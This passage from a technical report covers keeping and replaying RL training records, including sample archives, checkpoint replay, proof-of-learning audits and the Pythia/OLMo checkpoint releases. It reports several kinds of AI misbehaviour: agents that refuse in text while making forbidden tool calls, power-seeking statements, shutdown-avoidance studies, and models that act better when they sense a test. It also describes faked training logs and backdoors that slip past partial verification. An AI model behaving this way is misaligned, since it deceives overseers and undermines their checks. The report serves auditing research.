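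An unrecorded failure during training can change the model. The Verifiers library, for example, gives a sample a score of zero if the reward function crashes. If 5 of 16 answers are correct but the grader crashes on one of the correct ones, the measured success rate falls from 0.31 to 0.25. In the update formula given earlier, the coefficient for that answer changes from +0.69 to −0.25, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. An archive that contains only the zero would not show that the grader had crashed.

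Masters and colleagues also took existing model outputs and scored them under different rules.

| Benchmark | What they varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and GPQA | How the program ran the test or extracted the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp | Fixed rules or a model as judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing patch counted as a failure | Gap between two systems fell from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
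| τ-bench | Grading by final database state or by tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench | Above-median result or gold medal | Pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% |

The largest change is the least surprising, since a gold medal is harder to win than an above-median result. The τ-bench result is more troubling because two reasonable ways of grading the same trajectories rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. A developer that kept only the scores couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the grader.

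Old logs were also useful for questions that the original researchers had not asked. In one safety benchmark, 4,855 responses had passed as safe based on their text, but 1,002 of them included forbidden tool calls, which an archive of final replies would not have included. In 997 of those responses, the agent refused the request in its text while making the call.

These examples show that retained records can be useful, but not how often they are. Masters and colleagues selected the examples from a wider search of public releases, most of which contained only final outputs. They did not test the format on an archive as large as the hypothetical run's.

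### Searching and reading the archive

Most of the labour comes before anyone searches the record. Separate programs often generate, grade and filter the samples, and each has only part of the record. These parts are easy to join later if the sampler gives every sample an identifier and the other programs copy it into their logs. Without identifiers, an engineer might have to match samples by their text, which fails when a model gives the same short answer hundreds of times. Four weeks of an engineer's time, at an assumed $5,000 a week, would cost as much as almost ten years of Standard storage for the full 8 TB record.

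Simple searches then need little time or hardware. An index of the short fields would take roughly 15 GB and fit on a laptop. Searching all the text for a word at 1 GB per second would take 44 minutes on one machine, or less than three minutes on 16.

Having a language model read everything costs far more. The total would be $655,000 for every dollar charged per million input tokens, or $65,500 at an assumed price of $0.10 and $3.3 million at $5. A developer could also run its own model. One that uses 30 billion parameters per token performs about 60 billion calculations to read each token. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion calculations per second, reading the whole archive would take about 27,000 GPU-hours and cost $120,000 at $4.40 an hour. This estimate excludes the model's output and the extra computation that long texts require.

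Reading everything would also produce many false alarms. About 490 samples in the hypothetical run would contain the suppressed power-seeking statements discussed earlier. If a reader found all 490 but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other samples, people would have about 33,000 flags to check, which would take nearly 2,800 hours at five minutes each.

### When a random sample is enough

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of all samples, the chance of finding it at least once in n random samples is

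1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p. The table shows the chance for behaviours of different rarity, assuming the reader recognises every instance and reading costs $1 per million tokens.

| Samples read | Cost | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | $20 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | $200 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
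| 100,000 | $2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

For $2,000, a developer could almost certainly catch anything that occurs once in 10,000 samples, or about 3,300 times in the run. If the reader recognises only half of the instances, the developer needs to have twice as many samples read for the same chance of catching one.

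Finding a behaviour once takes fewer samples than measuring how common it is. If the true rate is 2%, 10,000 random samples will estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions. Estimates from very small samples can be badly wrong. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 examples and 4 points with 500.

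The retained samples should also be spread across the run. Suppose an exploit appears for only 100 of the 4,000 steps, in one of every 1,000 samples during those steps. Keeping 40 whole steps chosen at random would preserve 1% of the run but have only a 64% chance of including the exploit. Drawing the same number of samples individually from all steps would include it more than 99.9% of the time. But individual draws break up the groups used to calculate each sample's advantage, so the developer should keep the scores of every sample even if it keeps the text of only a few.

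Storage for ordinary text is so cheap that the developer can keep everything and use random sampling only to decide what to read. For screenshots, sandbox states and expert-routing records, it may also have to use random sampling to decide what to store, and it then can't go back to examine a particular trajectory that it didn't keep. To avoid bias, the sampler can use a hash of each sample's identifier to decide whether to store it, as soon as the sample is generated and before any grader has scored it.

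## Rebuilding a deleted checkpoint by replay

A developer who has deleted a checkpoint can sometimes rebuild it by replay, which means loading an earlier full training state and running the same steps again. Saving fewer states reduces storage but increases recomputation. If the developer saves one every g steps, a randomly chosen step is equally likely to be any of the g steps after a save. Running training up to and including that step therefore takes, on average,

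(g + 1) / 2 steps

In the hypothetical run, a step takes about 20 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, so each one costs roughly $1,500 to repeat.

| Steps between saves | Full states kept | Deep Archive, per year | Average replay | Cost of one rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | $53,100 | 5.5 steps | $8,300 |
| 50 | 80 | $10,600 | 25.5 steps | $38,300 |
| 100 | 40 | $5,300 | 50.5 steps | $75,800 |
| 1,000 | 4 | $530 | 500.5 steps | $750,000 |

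Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100 costs $47,800 more a year and makes each rebuild $67,500 cheaper. The extra expense pays for itself if the developer needs a rebuild at least once every 17 months.

Replay is a poor choice when only the weights are needed. The archive of snapshots and deltas described earlier keeps the weights of every step for about $2,700 a year, so one 50-step rebuild costs as much as 28 years of that storage. Replay makes more sense if the developer never saved the deltas, needs the optimizer state that deltas leave out, or wants to check that the recorded training produced the saved weights.

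### Exact replay of small fine-tuning runs

In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a replay system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check the work. The company trains a LoRA adapter. Each checkpoint contains the adapter's weights, both Adam moments, the optimizer's step counters, the scheduler and random-number states, and the position in the data. The base model never changes, so all checkpoints can share one copy.

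At every step, the company records the loss, the learning rate, the size of the update, and hashes (similar to checksums) of the training state before and after the update and of the batch it used. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. After the last step, the company publishes hashes that cover all the records and the final weights. The auditor draws the steps to check only after that, so the company can't change its records to suit the draw.

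The auditor picks about 80% of the steps to check from the 15% with the most unusual loss changes and update sizes, and picks the rest at random from all the steps not yet chosen. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, reruns training up to that step, and compares the results with the records along the way. If the step comes directly after a checkpoint, the auditor also reruns the previous interval, because checking the change in loss requires the loss from the step before.

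Xia and colleagues tested auditing by replay on a 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every five steps. They falsified the loss at step 19 and the update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replayed one was 0.085. The audit replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, while the original training took 363 seconds.

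Concentrating the audit on unusual steps works only for faults that look unusual. In longer test runs, the 15% of steps ranked most unusual included 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In one comparison using skipped updates, this method made the audit 38% slower than choosing steps purely at random.

In separate tests, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit (900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B). Replay needed the same type of GPU and software as the original training.

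Xia and colleagues calculated how storage and replay change with the checkpoint interval for a 200-step run. The file counts below include the initial state. The last interval listed is longer than the run, so every replay starts from the initial state.

| Steps between checkpoints | Files | Total size | Average replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 824 MB | 5.5 steps |
| 50 | 5 | 196 MB | 25.5 steps |
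| 100 | 3 | 118 MB | 50.5 steps |
| 500 | 1 | 39 MB | 100.5 steps |

These are adapter checkpoints of 39 MB each, or 61 MB in the 7-billion-parameter audit. A full state in the hypothetical run takes 12 TB, at least 200,000 times as much. Storage was therefore not a constraint for Xia and colleagues, who chose to save every five steps by weighing time spent writing checkpoints against time spent on replay. They wanted writing to take less than 2% of training time. They estimated that saving at every step would take 4.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while saving every five steps would take 1.0% and 1.5%. With a checkpoint every five steps, an audit of ten steps would need about 28 steps of replay, compared with 47 if the company saved every ten steps. They calculated these figures with a model based on measured write speeds and step times, and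 did not time audits at each interval.

For a large run, storage becomes a limit before saving time does. At the saving speed that Yao and He measured, a developer could write a full state every four steps and stay under the same 2%. In the hypothetical run, that would produce 1,000 states, which would take up 12 PB and cost $133,000 a year to store in Deep Archive.

Exact replay also slows down the original training, because the trainer must use deterministic methods throughout. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown was 13% with sequences of 512 tokens, 26% with 1,024 and 50% with 2,048. Hashing and recording accounted for less than 1%. Samples in the hypothetical run average 20,000 tokens, far beyond the tested range, so its slowdown could be even greater. Even 13% of the run's $6 million GPU bill would be about $800,000, more than it would cost to store full states from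 every step in Deep Archive for a year. A developer would need a reason besides saving on storage to train this way, such as easier debugging or outside verification.

### Why large reinforcement-learning runs are hard to repeat

Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the GPU is processing together.

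This matters a great deal when a model generates text. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the usual software can give a different output for the same request depending on what else is in the batch. A tiny change in probability occasionally changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that different token. If this happened to one token in a million, about 2% of 20,000-token samples would diverge, or roughly 160 of the 8,192 in each step of the hypothetical run. Some of them would receive different rewards, so the update would produce a slightly different model, which would then generate the next batch.

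Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the software that generates samples and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that make these probabilities match bit for bit. One of them, described in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), adds numbers in pairs, following a tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the model.

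*QaRL* (2026) notes that a fixed order is slower because it limits a GPU's freedom to run work in parallel and schedule it as it goes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that one set of rewritten routines lost about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed. It also reports that the company DeepSeek made its frontier training system deterministic from end to end for the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so a large developer can do this if it considers the benefits worth the slowdown.

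Getting the same bits on different hardware takes much more work. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs so that anyone could repeat any step exactly on a single device, including an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. They fixed the order of every sum, made all devices round combined multiply-add operations the same way, and replaced numbers extremely close to zero with zero. They also made each random number depend only on the seed and its position, and kept the data in the same order for any number of GPUs.

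Their training ran at about a fifth of the speed of an optimized ordinary version, even with 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown. A 16-bit version with the same guarantee was almost nine times slower than the ordinary one. An archive meant to be opened in ten years may need this stronger guarantee, because the original type of GPU may be hard to find by then.

With asynchronous generation, a rerun from the same checkpoint will probably assemble different batches, because a random seed doesn't determine timing. When a trainer sends out new weights while the generators are still producing samples, a busy network or one slow machine can change which model version generates the next token and which samples finish in time for an update.

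Replaying an agent's session also depends on conditions outside the training code. A website may have changed since the original run, a package may have a new version, or a test may time out on a slower machine. In the audits by Zarov and colleagues, some agents downloaded solutions from GitHub during their tasks. If the owner has since removed one of those repositories, a rerun can't reproduce the sessions that used it.

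Saved samples solve many of these problems, because the replay can read the original tokens instead of generating new ones.

| What can change in a rerun | Does an archive of samples fix it? |
|---|---|
| Rounding during generation | Yes |
| Which model version wrote each token | Yes |
| Which samples went into each update | Yes, if the log also gives their order |
| Websites and tools | Yes, if the samples include what the tools returned |
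| Grader scores | Yes, if the archive includes them |
| Rounding during training | No |
| Training software and hardware | No |

Saved samples also make replay much cheaper. If generation took five times as much compute as training, as Ai2 estimated for its 32-billion-parameter model, skipping generation would cut the cost of repeating a step from $1,500 to $250. The average 50-step rebuild would cost about $12,600. Only the trainer would then need to be deterministic, so a 13% slowdown would add about $130,000 to the hypothetical run instead of $800,000.

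Replaying reinforcement learning from saved samples looks much like replaying the supervised fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues tested, since the trainer reads a fixed set of texts in a fixed order. That is a good reason to expect exact replay to work here too. But they trained only small adapters on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a developer should test a few replayed steps on its own system before relying on exact replay.

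### Approximate replay from saved samples

If exact replay is impossible, a developer might repeat the original updates on the saved samples and accept small rounding differences. Sheng and colleagues tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose, then fell almost to zero by step 100.

The update formula given earlier explains why. Here p is again the original model's success rate, and "direction" means the parameter change that makes the replayed model more likely to write a given answer. Leaving out the prompt's weight, the average update from the saved samples is

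p × (average direction over correct answers − average direction over all answers)

In the original run, the model was updated on answers it had written itself. The directions that would make each answer more likely averaged to zero, because a model can't make everything it writes more likely at once. Once the replayed model differs even slightly from the original, this average is no longer zero, and subtracting it pushes the replayed model further from the original.

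Suppose the original model often gave a certain wrong answer, and the replayed model already gives it half as often. The saved samples still contain the answer at the original rate, so the updates keep reducing its probability as strongly as before. In live training, the answer would become rarer in new batches and this effect would weaken, but the saved samples don't change, so the difference between the replayed model and the original grows.

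Sheng and colleagues tested a common correction that reweights each token by how much more or less likely the replayed model is to produce it than the original model. With it, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, when its score dropped sharply. Another correction slowed the drift in a smaller model, but that replay also eventually fell behind the original run.

Maximum-likelihood replay rebuilds a deleted checkpoint by training a model to imitate the samples generated during the original run. It starts from the same base model and makes one ordinary fine-tuning update on each batch, in the original order. It uses both correct and incorrect answers and needs no rewards. If the replayed model starts to drift, training on the next batch moves it back towards the model that generated the samples.

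The replayed model can improve even though some of the answers it imitates are wrong, because later batches come from a better model and contain more correct answers. It runs about a step behind the original, because it can learn from an update only when it trains on the next batch.

The table shows the average difference in score from the original model over 1,000 steps, across tests that allowed 1 to 32 attempts at each problem. The middle column gives the difference for the base model with no training, which indicates how much there was to recover.

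| Test | Untrained base model | Maximum-likelihood replay |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.5 points | 0.2 points |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 4.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 49.0 points | 0.6 points |

The logic puzzles are the most convincing case because the original training had changed the model so much. On AIME25, replay closed only a little over half of a small gap, but the test has only 30 problems, so some of the remaining difference may be noise.

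The order of the batches matters. When Sheng and colleagues replayed them in reverse, the MATH-500 score rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model reached the early batches. Shuffled batches gave a result in between. An archive without step numbers would therefore be much less useful for replay, even if it contained every sample.

The last batch of 4,096 samples, or 0.1% of the archive, was enough to recover only the final scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After repeated training on that batch, the model scored within 0.9 points of the original on the logic puzzles, whereas the base model's score differed by 71.9 points. In the hypothetical run, the text of the last batch takes up about 655 MB.

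Training on only the last batch was not always enough. With SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model trained on school-level maths, it left a gap of 5.2 points. Using the last five batches reduced the gap to 3.0 points, and using the last 50 reduced it to 0.9. In a maze task, a model trained on the last batch solved 15.7% of mazes on the first attempt, compared with 25.2% for the original. Using the last ten batches raised this to 24.7%. A developer who keeps only late batches should keep at least 50, since the extra storage costs almost nothing.

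These results come from language models of at most 4 billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer. A run that trains a large agent on long tasks, or rewards it for style, might behave differently.

Matching scores also don't mean that the weights match. On several maths tests, the replayed models did better than the originals when given many attempts, so they were not the same models. Sheng and colleagues also used the archive to train a different model with 600 million parameters, which did about as well on two maths tests as it did after ordinary distillation from the finished original. An auditor could use a replayed model to estimate how capable the original was at a given step, but not to examine the original's weights.

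A rare unwanted trait is harder to recover. If it appears in one of every 100,000 samples, the hypothetical run's last batch has about an 8% chance of containing at least one example. The full archive would contain about 330, but each would contribute to only one update, and the model might not learn the behaviour from so few. The model's maths score would look the same whether or not it did. A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, but Sheng and colleagues did not test for this.

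If the trait returned in a replayed model and the base model didn't have it, that would be good evidence that the samples carried it. If it didn't return, the auditor would learn little about whether the original model had it. For a trait that is visible in the text, searching the samples is cheaper and more reliable than replay. At $250 an update, repeating one 1,000-step round would cost about $250,000, while keeping a weights snapshot would have cost $22 a year.

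### Proving that a run took place

So far, replay has mostly served a developer who trusts its own records. An outsider may suspect that the developer invented the records or trained the model on data it did not disclose. Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses this by having the developer log checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier reruns some intervals, prioritizing those with large updates, and checks that the results are close to the logged checkpoints.

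A check that accepts approximate matches can be cheated. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) cite later research in which attackers built false logs that passed the check and took fewer resources to make than honest training. Xia and colleagues require exact matches because a cheat can stay within the tolerance at every step and still shift the model over many steps. A verifier who checks only some intervals can also miss a backdoor, which, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, may need only a few data points.

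SciCheck keeps a tolerance but adds a statistical test. The verifier trains a separate reference model, then compares its gradients, losses and weight changes with those the developer reported. The verifier also reruns ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. SciCheck detected every run in which the developer had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted training data, but accepted 31–47% of the runs in which the developer had invented the last 10% of the training.

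In the 300,000-parameter test, verification took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. The reference run and the statistical test took up nearly all of that time, while rerunning the ten segments took less than a second. Used alone, the reruns matched the full system's accuracy on two types of model and slightly beat it on the third. The verifier needed the reference run to set the tolerance, but exact replay wouldn't require one. Rerunning segments is therefore the more promising part of SciCheck for a large developer.

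If 10% of segments are invented, rerunning ten leaves a 35% chance of missing the fraud, and rerunning 29 reduces this to below 5%. These figures come from the random-sampling formula given earlier, and assume that every invented segment fails when rerun and that the developer can't predict which segments will be chosen. The method is much weaker against small changes. In the tests, a single tampered segment had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being chosen.

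SciCheck also lets the developer delete most checkpoints during training. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash covering that epoch's checkpoints, keeps the segments the verifier draws, and deletes the rest. This reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but it would leave very little for an investigator who later wanted to know when a behaviour began. A developer who knows that the verifier has drawn the last segment can also safely invent the rest of the run.

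Even a perfect replay shows only that the developer ran the training it recorded. If OpenAI had replayed the runs in which a grader accidentally saw the model's reasoning, the replay would have reproduced the error and still matched the record.

A developer that deletes full states can at least keep their hashes. At 32 bytes each, 4,000 hashes take up 128 KB. If someone later rebuilds a state, a matching hash shows that the copy is exact. Without a match, the rebuilt model may differ from the original even if their scores are similar. To convince outsiders, the developer would have to publish the hashes or give them to a third party during the run.

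## What Pythia and OLMo kept, and who used it

Outsiders need less proof from a developer that publishes its checkpoints, because they can test the old models themselves. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published checkpoints for its Pythia models, and Ai2 published them for its OLMo models. Both wanted to help researchers study training, and their releases are the best public evidence of how people use old checkpoints. Ai2's releases have gaps, and other groups retrained parts of its models to get the checkpoints they needed.

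### Pythia's 154 checkpoints

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a suite of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each of eight sizes twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. They fixed the order of the training text and published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch for any step. The suite covers only pretraining, so it is a precedent for keeping checkpoints but not generated samples.

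The Pythia team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained weights at step 0, the weights at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the weights at every 1,000th step until training ended at step 143,000. Of the other model families they compared, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with at least 30 per model, and most of the rest had one or two.

A model changes fastest at the start of training. With a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, researchers would have nothing between random weights and a model trained on two billion tokens. Ten extra checkpoints fall in that gap, each at double the step number of the one before and so trained on twice as much text. They cover the first 0.4% of the run and add about 7% to the storage.

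Tests of OLMo 2 checkpoints show a similar slowdown on a longer scale. *How2Everything* (2026) scored them on How2Bench, a benchmark built from how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.09 to 7.10 during the first fifth of pretraining, but only to 10.43 over the remaining four fifths. It then jumped to 22.29 after midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, and reached 27.36 after post-training. A new stage can start another period of rapid change, so a developer should save checkpoints frequently again when each stage begins.

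Pythia's eight sizes total 24.7 billion parameters, or 49.5 billion counting both copies of each. At 2 bytes per parameter, one save of the whole suite takes 99 GB, and all 154 saves take 15.2 TB. At the prices given earlier, storing them would cost about $170 a year in Deep Archive or $3,900 in Standard storage.

### What the first studies needed

Biderman and colleagues published three case studies with the models, and each relied on different records.

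| Question | Records needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model memorise more of the text it reads late in training? | Finished model and the order of the training text | Order made little difference |
| When does accuracy start to depend on how often a term appears? | Weights at many steps and the text read before each | After step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters |
| Would different text have reduced gender bias? | Full training state near the end and the remaining text in order | Yes, on both tests |

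To test memorisation, the team gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The matches closely fitted a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a constant average rate, although the team had expected more matches from text late in the run. The test didn't need earlier checkpoints, but the team's practical advice relies on them. The team suggests that developers put sensitive text at the start of training, which gives them a better chance of noticing memorisation in a partly trained model before the run ends.

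For the second study, the team tested the models on arithmetic and trivia questions at successive checkpoints and counted how often each number or name had appeared in the training text up to that point. In the larger models, a link between frequency and accuracy emerged 45% of the way through training. The team could have found the link using only the finished models, but they needed the intermediate checkpoints to see when it began.

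The gender-bias study is the most useful precedent for investigating what causes a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues restarted four models from saved weights and optimizer state and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21%.

The retrained models chose stereotyped answers less often, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring stereotypes to going against them. Because only the pronouns had changed, this is good evidence that the pronouns influenced the bias. One of the two bias tests gave noisy results over training, and the team could not tell whether the model or the test caused the noise.

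A developer could use the same design to study a habit like the goblins by resuming fine-tuning from a saved full state, leaving out the answers that mention creatures, and checking whether the habit still develops. A snapshot of the weights alone would allow only an approximate version, because restarting the optimizer would introduce a second difference between the runs.

### From base models to reinforcement learning

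Ai2 extended this kind of release to post-training in March 2025. According to the model card, Ai2 offers weights from every 20 steps of reinforcement learning for its *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*. Each set is a "revision", a labelled version in the model's repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

The pretraining checkpoints take up much more space. Based on step numbers in the public repository, one seems to have been saved every 1,000 steps, up to step 721,901. At 2 bytes per parameter, about 720 checkpoints of this 32-billion-parameter model would take 46 TB, three times as much as all of Pythia.

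In the Hugging Face discussion *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?*, the user KnutJaegersberg noted that two checkpoints had fewer than the expected 29 weight files. Someone replied that the checkpoints for steps 97,000 and 98,000 were indeed incomplete and promised to upload them again. A routine file count would have found the problem before any user did.

Frequent checkpoints also slowed training. Ai2 already saved them asynchronously, but when 1,024 processes uploaded their parts at once, they congested the network that managed the cluster and training almost stopped. Ai2 raised overall throughput by 30% by saving less often and limiting the upload speed. The slowdown was therefore far larger than the few percent that Yao and He's measurements implied. Ai2 doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so a developer who wants frequent checkpoints should try limiting the upload speed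 before saving less often.

With Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", which *Olmo 3* defines as including "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". The public files come close to this for the base models but are less consistently complete for post-training. The table uses Ai2's model cards and the steps outside researchers have reported using.

| Model and stage | Intermediate weights | Spacing |
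|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, reinforcement learning | Yes | 20 steps |
| Olmo 3 base models, all three stages | Yes | Not given on the 32B card |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Not given |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, preference tuning | None announced | None |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably 25 steps |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, reinforcement learning | Yes | Not given |
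| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, reinforcement learning | Last few only | Not given |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Yes, by subject | Not given |

"Think" models reason at length before answering, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 25-step figure is inferred from one study of the 7B Think model, in which all 13 intermediate steps are multiples of 25. For preference tuning, Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* explains how to list revisions but lacks the statement on other cards that checkpoints have been released.

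The gap for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct was an accident. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, a "checkpointing issue" left only the final few checkpoints to release. Ai2 lost most of the checkpoints from one of its largest reinforcement-learning runs even though openness was a central aim of the project. A developer that keeps checkpoints only as a precaution could easily make the same mistake and not notice until it needed them for an investigation.

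Merging checkpoints, usually by averaging their weights, makes the history of the base model harder to follow. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B* describes two separate midtraining runs, which Ai2 merged before the next stage, and a final model merged from four checkpoints. The finished base model is therefore not a checkpoint from any run, and an archive needs the merging recipe to connect it to its sources.

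Ai2 also chose between competing runs. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32B model, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Its table of released models lists only one fine-tuned model for each line. The unsuccessful candidates are also a kind of rejected sample, and an auditor would need them to see whether a trait had helped one candidate get chosen. Keeping the final weights of the other three models would take 192 GB.

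Ai2 could have afforded to save much more. It spent another 21 days on 224 GPUs to turn Olmo 3 Think 32B into version 3.1, which comes to about $226,000 at its estimate of $2 per GPU-hour. Storing the full weights from all 2,300 reinforcement-learning steps would take 147 TB and cost about $1,600 a year in Deep Archive.

### Samples and optimizer states

The list of released items at the front of *Olmo 3* includes models, datasets for each stage, code and training logs. It omits optimizer states and the answers the models wrote during reinforcement learning, though the datasets for that stage provide prompts. Unless the logs contain some of the answers, outsiders have the models before and after an update but not the samples that caused it.

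Ai2 did release "rejected" answers for preference tuning, but these came from the small Qwen model mentioned earlier, not from Olmo. The released datasets also leave out the groups in which every answer got the same score, which Ai2's trainer drops.

Outsiders can partly make up for this. To learn what the filter removed around step 100, they can load that checkpoint, give it the published prompts and grade the new answers with Ai2's code. This would give a good estimate of how often a trait appeared before filtering, but it wouldn't recover the particular answers Ai2 trained on. It would also work less well where the grader was another model whose version has changed.

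### What researchers did with the OLMo checkpoints

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used the checkpoints for safety research on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals will seek similar means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The study gave 76 test tasks to 16 versions of Olmo 3 7B Think: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference tuning, 13 from reinforcement learning, and the final model. The prompts, settings and graders stayed the same, so any change in the scores should come from the model.

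The 13 steps are close together early on and further apart later, from 50, 75 and 100 to 800, 1,050 and 1,375. The researchers also saved the responses, which let them score the same text with a second judge. Even with these checkpoints, the study could miss a modest change, because it used only 76 tasks and the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 11 points. It also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off many answers from a model trained to reason at length.

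Other researchers start new training from old checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran reinforcement learning with random rewards on 25 pretraining and 12 midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Random rewards can't teach the model which answers are correct, so the method tests what each checkpoint could already do. It used the same training conditions for every checkpoint and varied the inputs separately. These experiments need only the saved weights, because each one is a new run with its own optimizer.

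*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) investigates where reasoning models picked up the word "Wait", which they often write before reconsidering an answer. It uses the Olmo 3 RL-Zero series. The researchers know only that the last model in the series came after step 1,900, because Ai2 did not document its step number, which would have taken a few bytes to record.

They also note that their own reinforcement-learning run is the only condition they studied that has two random seeds. With a single run, nobody can tell whether a behavior that appears at step 400 is typical of the training method or due to chance. A second run would help answer that more than more closely spaced checkpoints from the first, but it would cost far more.

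### Reruns by outsiders

Two groups repeated parts of Olmo's supervised fine-tuning and published the checkpoints, presumably because Ai2 had none at the steps they wanted. The first rerun, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, covers the first 100 steps of the 32B Think model's fine-tuning, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The group made it to trace when the model begins to write in its reasoning that it may be taking a test. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

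The group used Ai2's training code and tokenized data, in the original order. If each step had a million tokens, as in the recipe for the 7B model, 100 steps would take about 14 GPU-hours at the speed Ai2 reports for pretraining, or $28 at $2 an hour. Even several times that amount would be small, so the main requirements were a machine with enough memory, the skill to run the code, and Ai2's public data.

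The second rerun is *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints*, by OpenEuroLLM, a European project that builds open models. It has 20 checkpoints across all 42,856 steps of the 7B Think model's fine-tuning. The first ones are 500 to 1,000 steps apart, and the last are more than 4,000 apart. OpenEuroLLM says it saved more often early on because the changes are most dramatic then.

How dense the checkpoints need to be depends on the question, however. OpenEuroLLM's first checkpoint is at step 500, long after the 100 steps the evaluation-awareness study needed. A doubling schedule like Pythia's, with checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on before the wider spacing begins, would have covered both cases.

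This rerun processed 45.4 billion tokens. At Ai2's pretraining speed, it would have taken about 1,640 GPU-hours and cost $3,300, though the longer training sequences probably made it slower. The 20 snapshots take up 280 GB. If Ai2 had saved them during its own run, storing them would have cost about $3 a year in Deep Archive.

A rerun also produces a slightly different model. OpenEuroLLM had language models judge its final model's answers against those of Ai2's on two benchmarks, and reports that the reproduction succeeded. This is reasonable evidence that the two models behave alike, but not that they developed every trait at the same step. The 100-step rerun is harder to check because it stops long before the point that any finished model reached, though its identical data order makes a close match more likely.

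OpenEuroLLM later published a rerun of the next stage. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, that run started from the last checkpoint of the Think rerun, as Ai2's recipe requires. Any difference between the Think rerun and Ai2's model therefore carried over into the later run.

### How far this applies to a frontier developer

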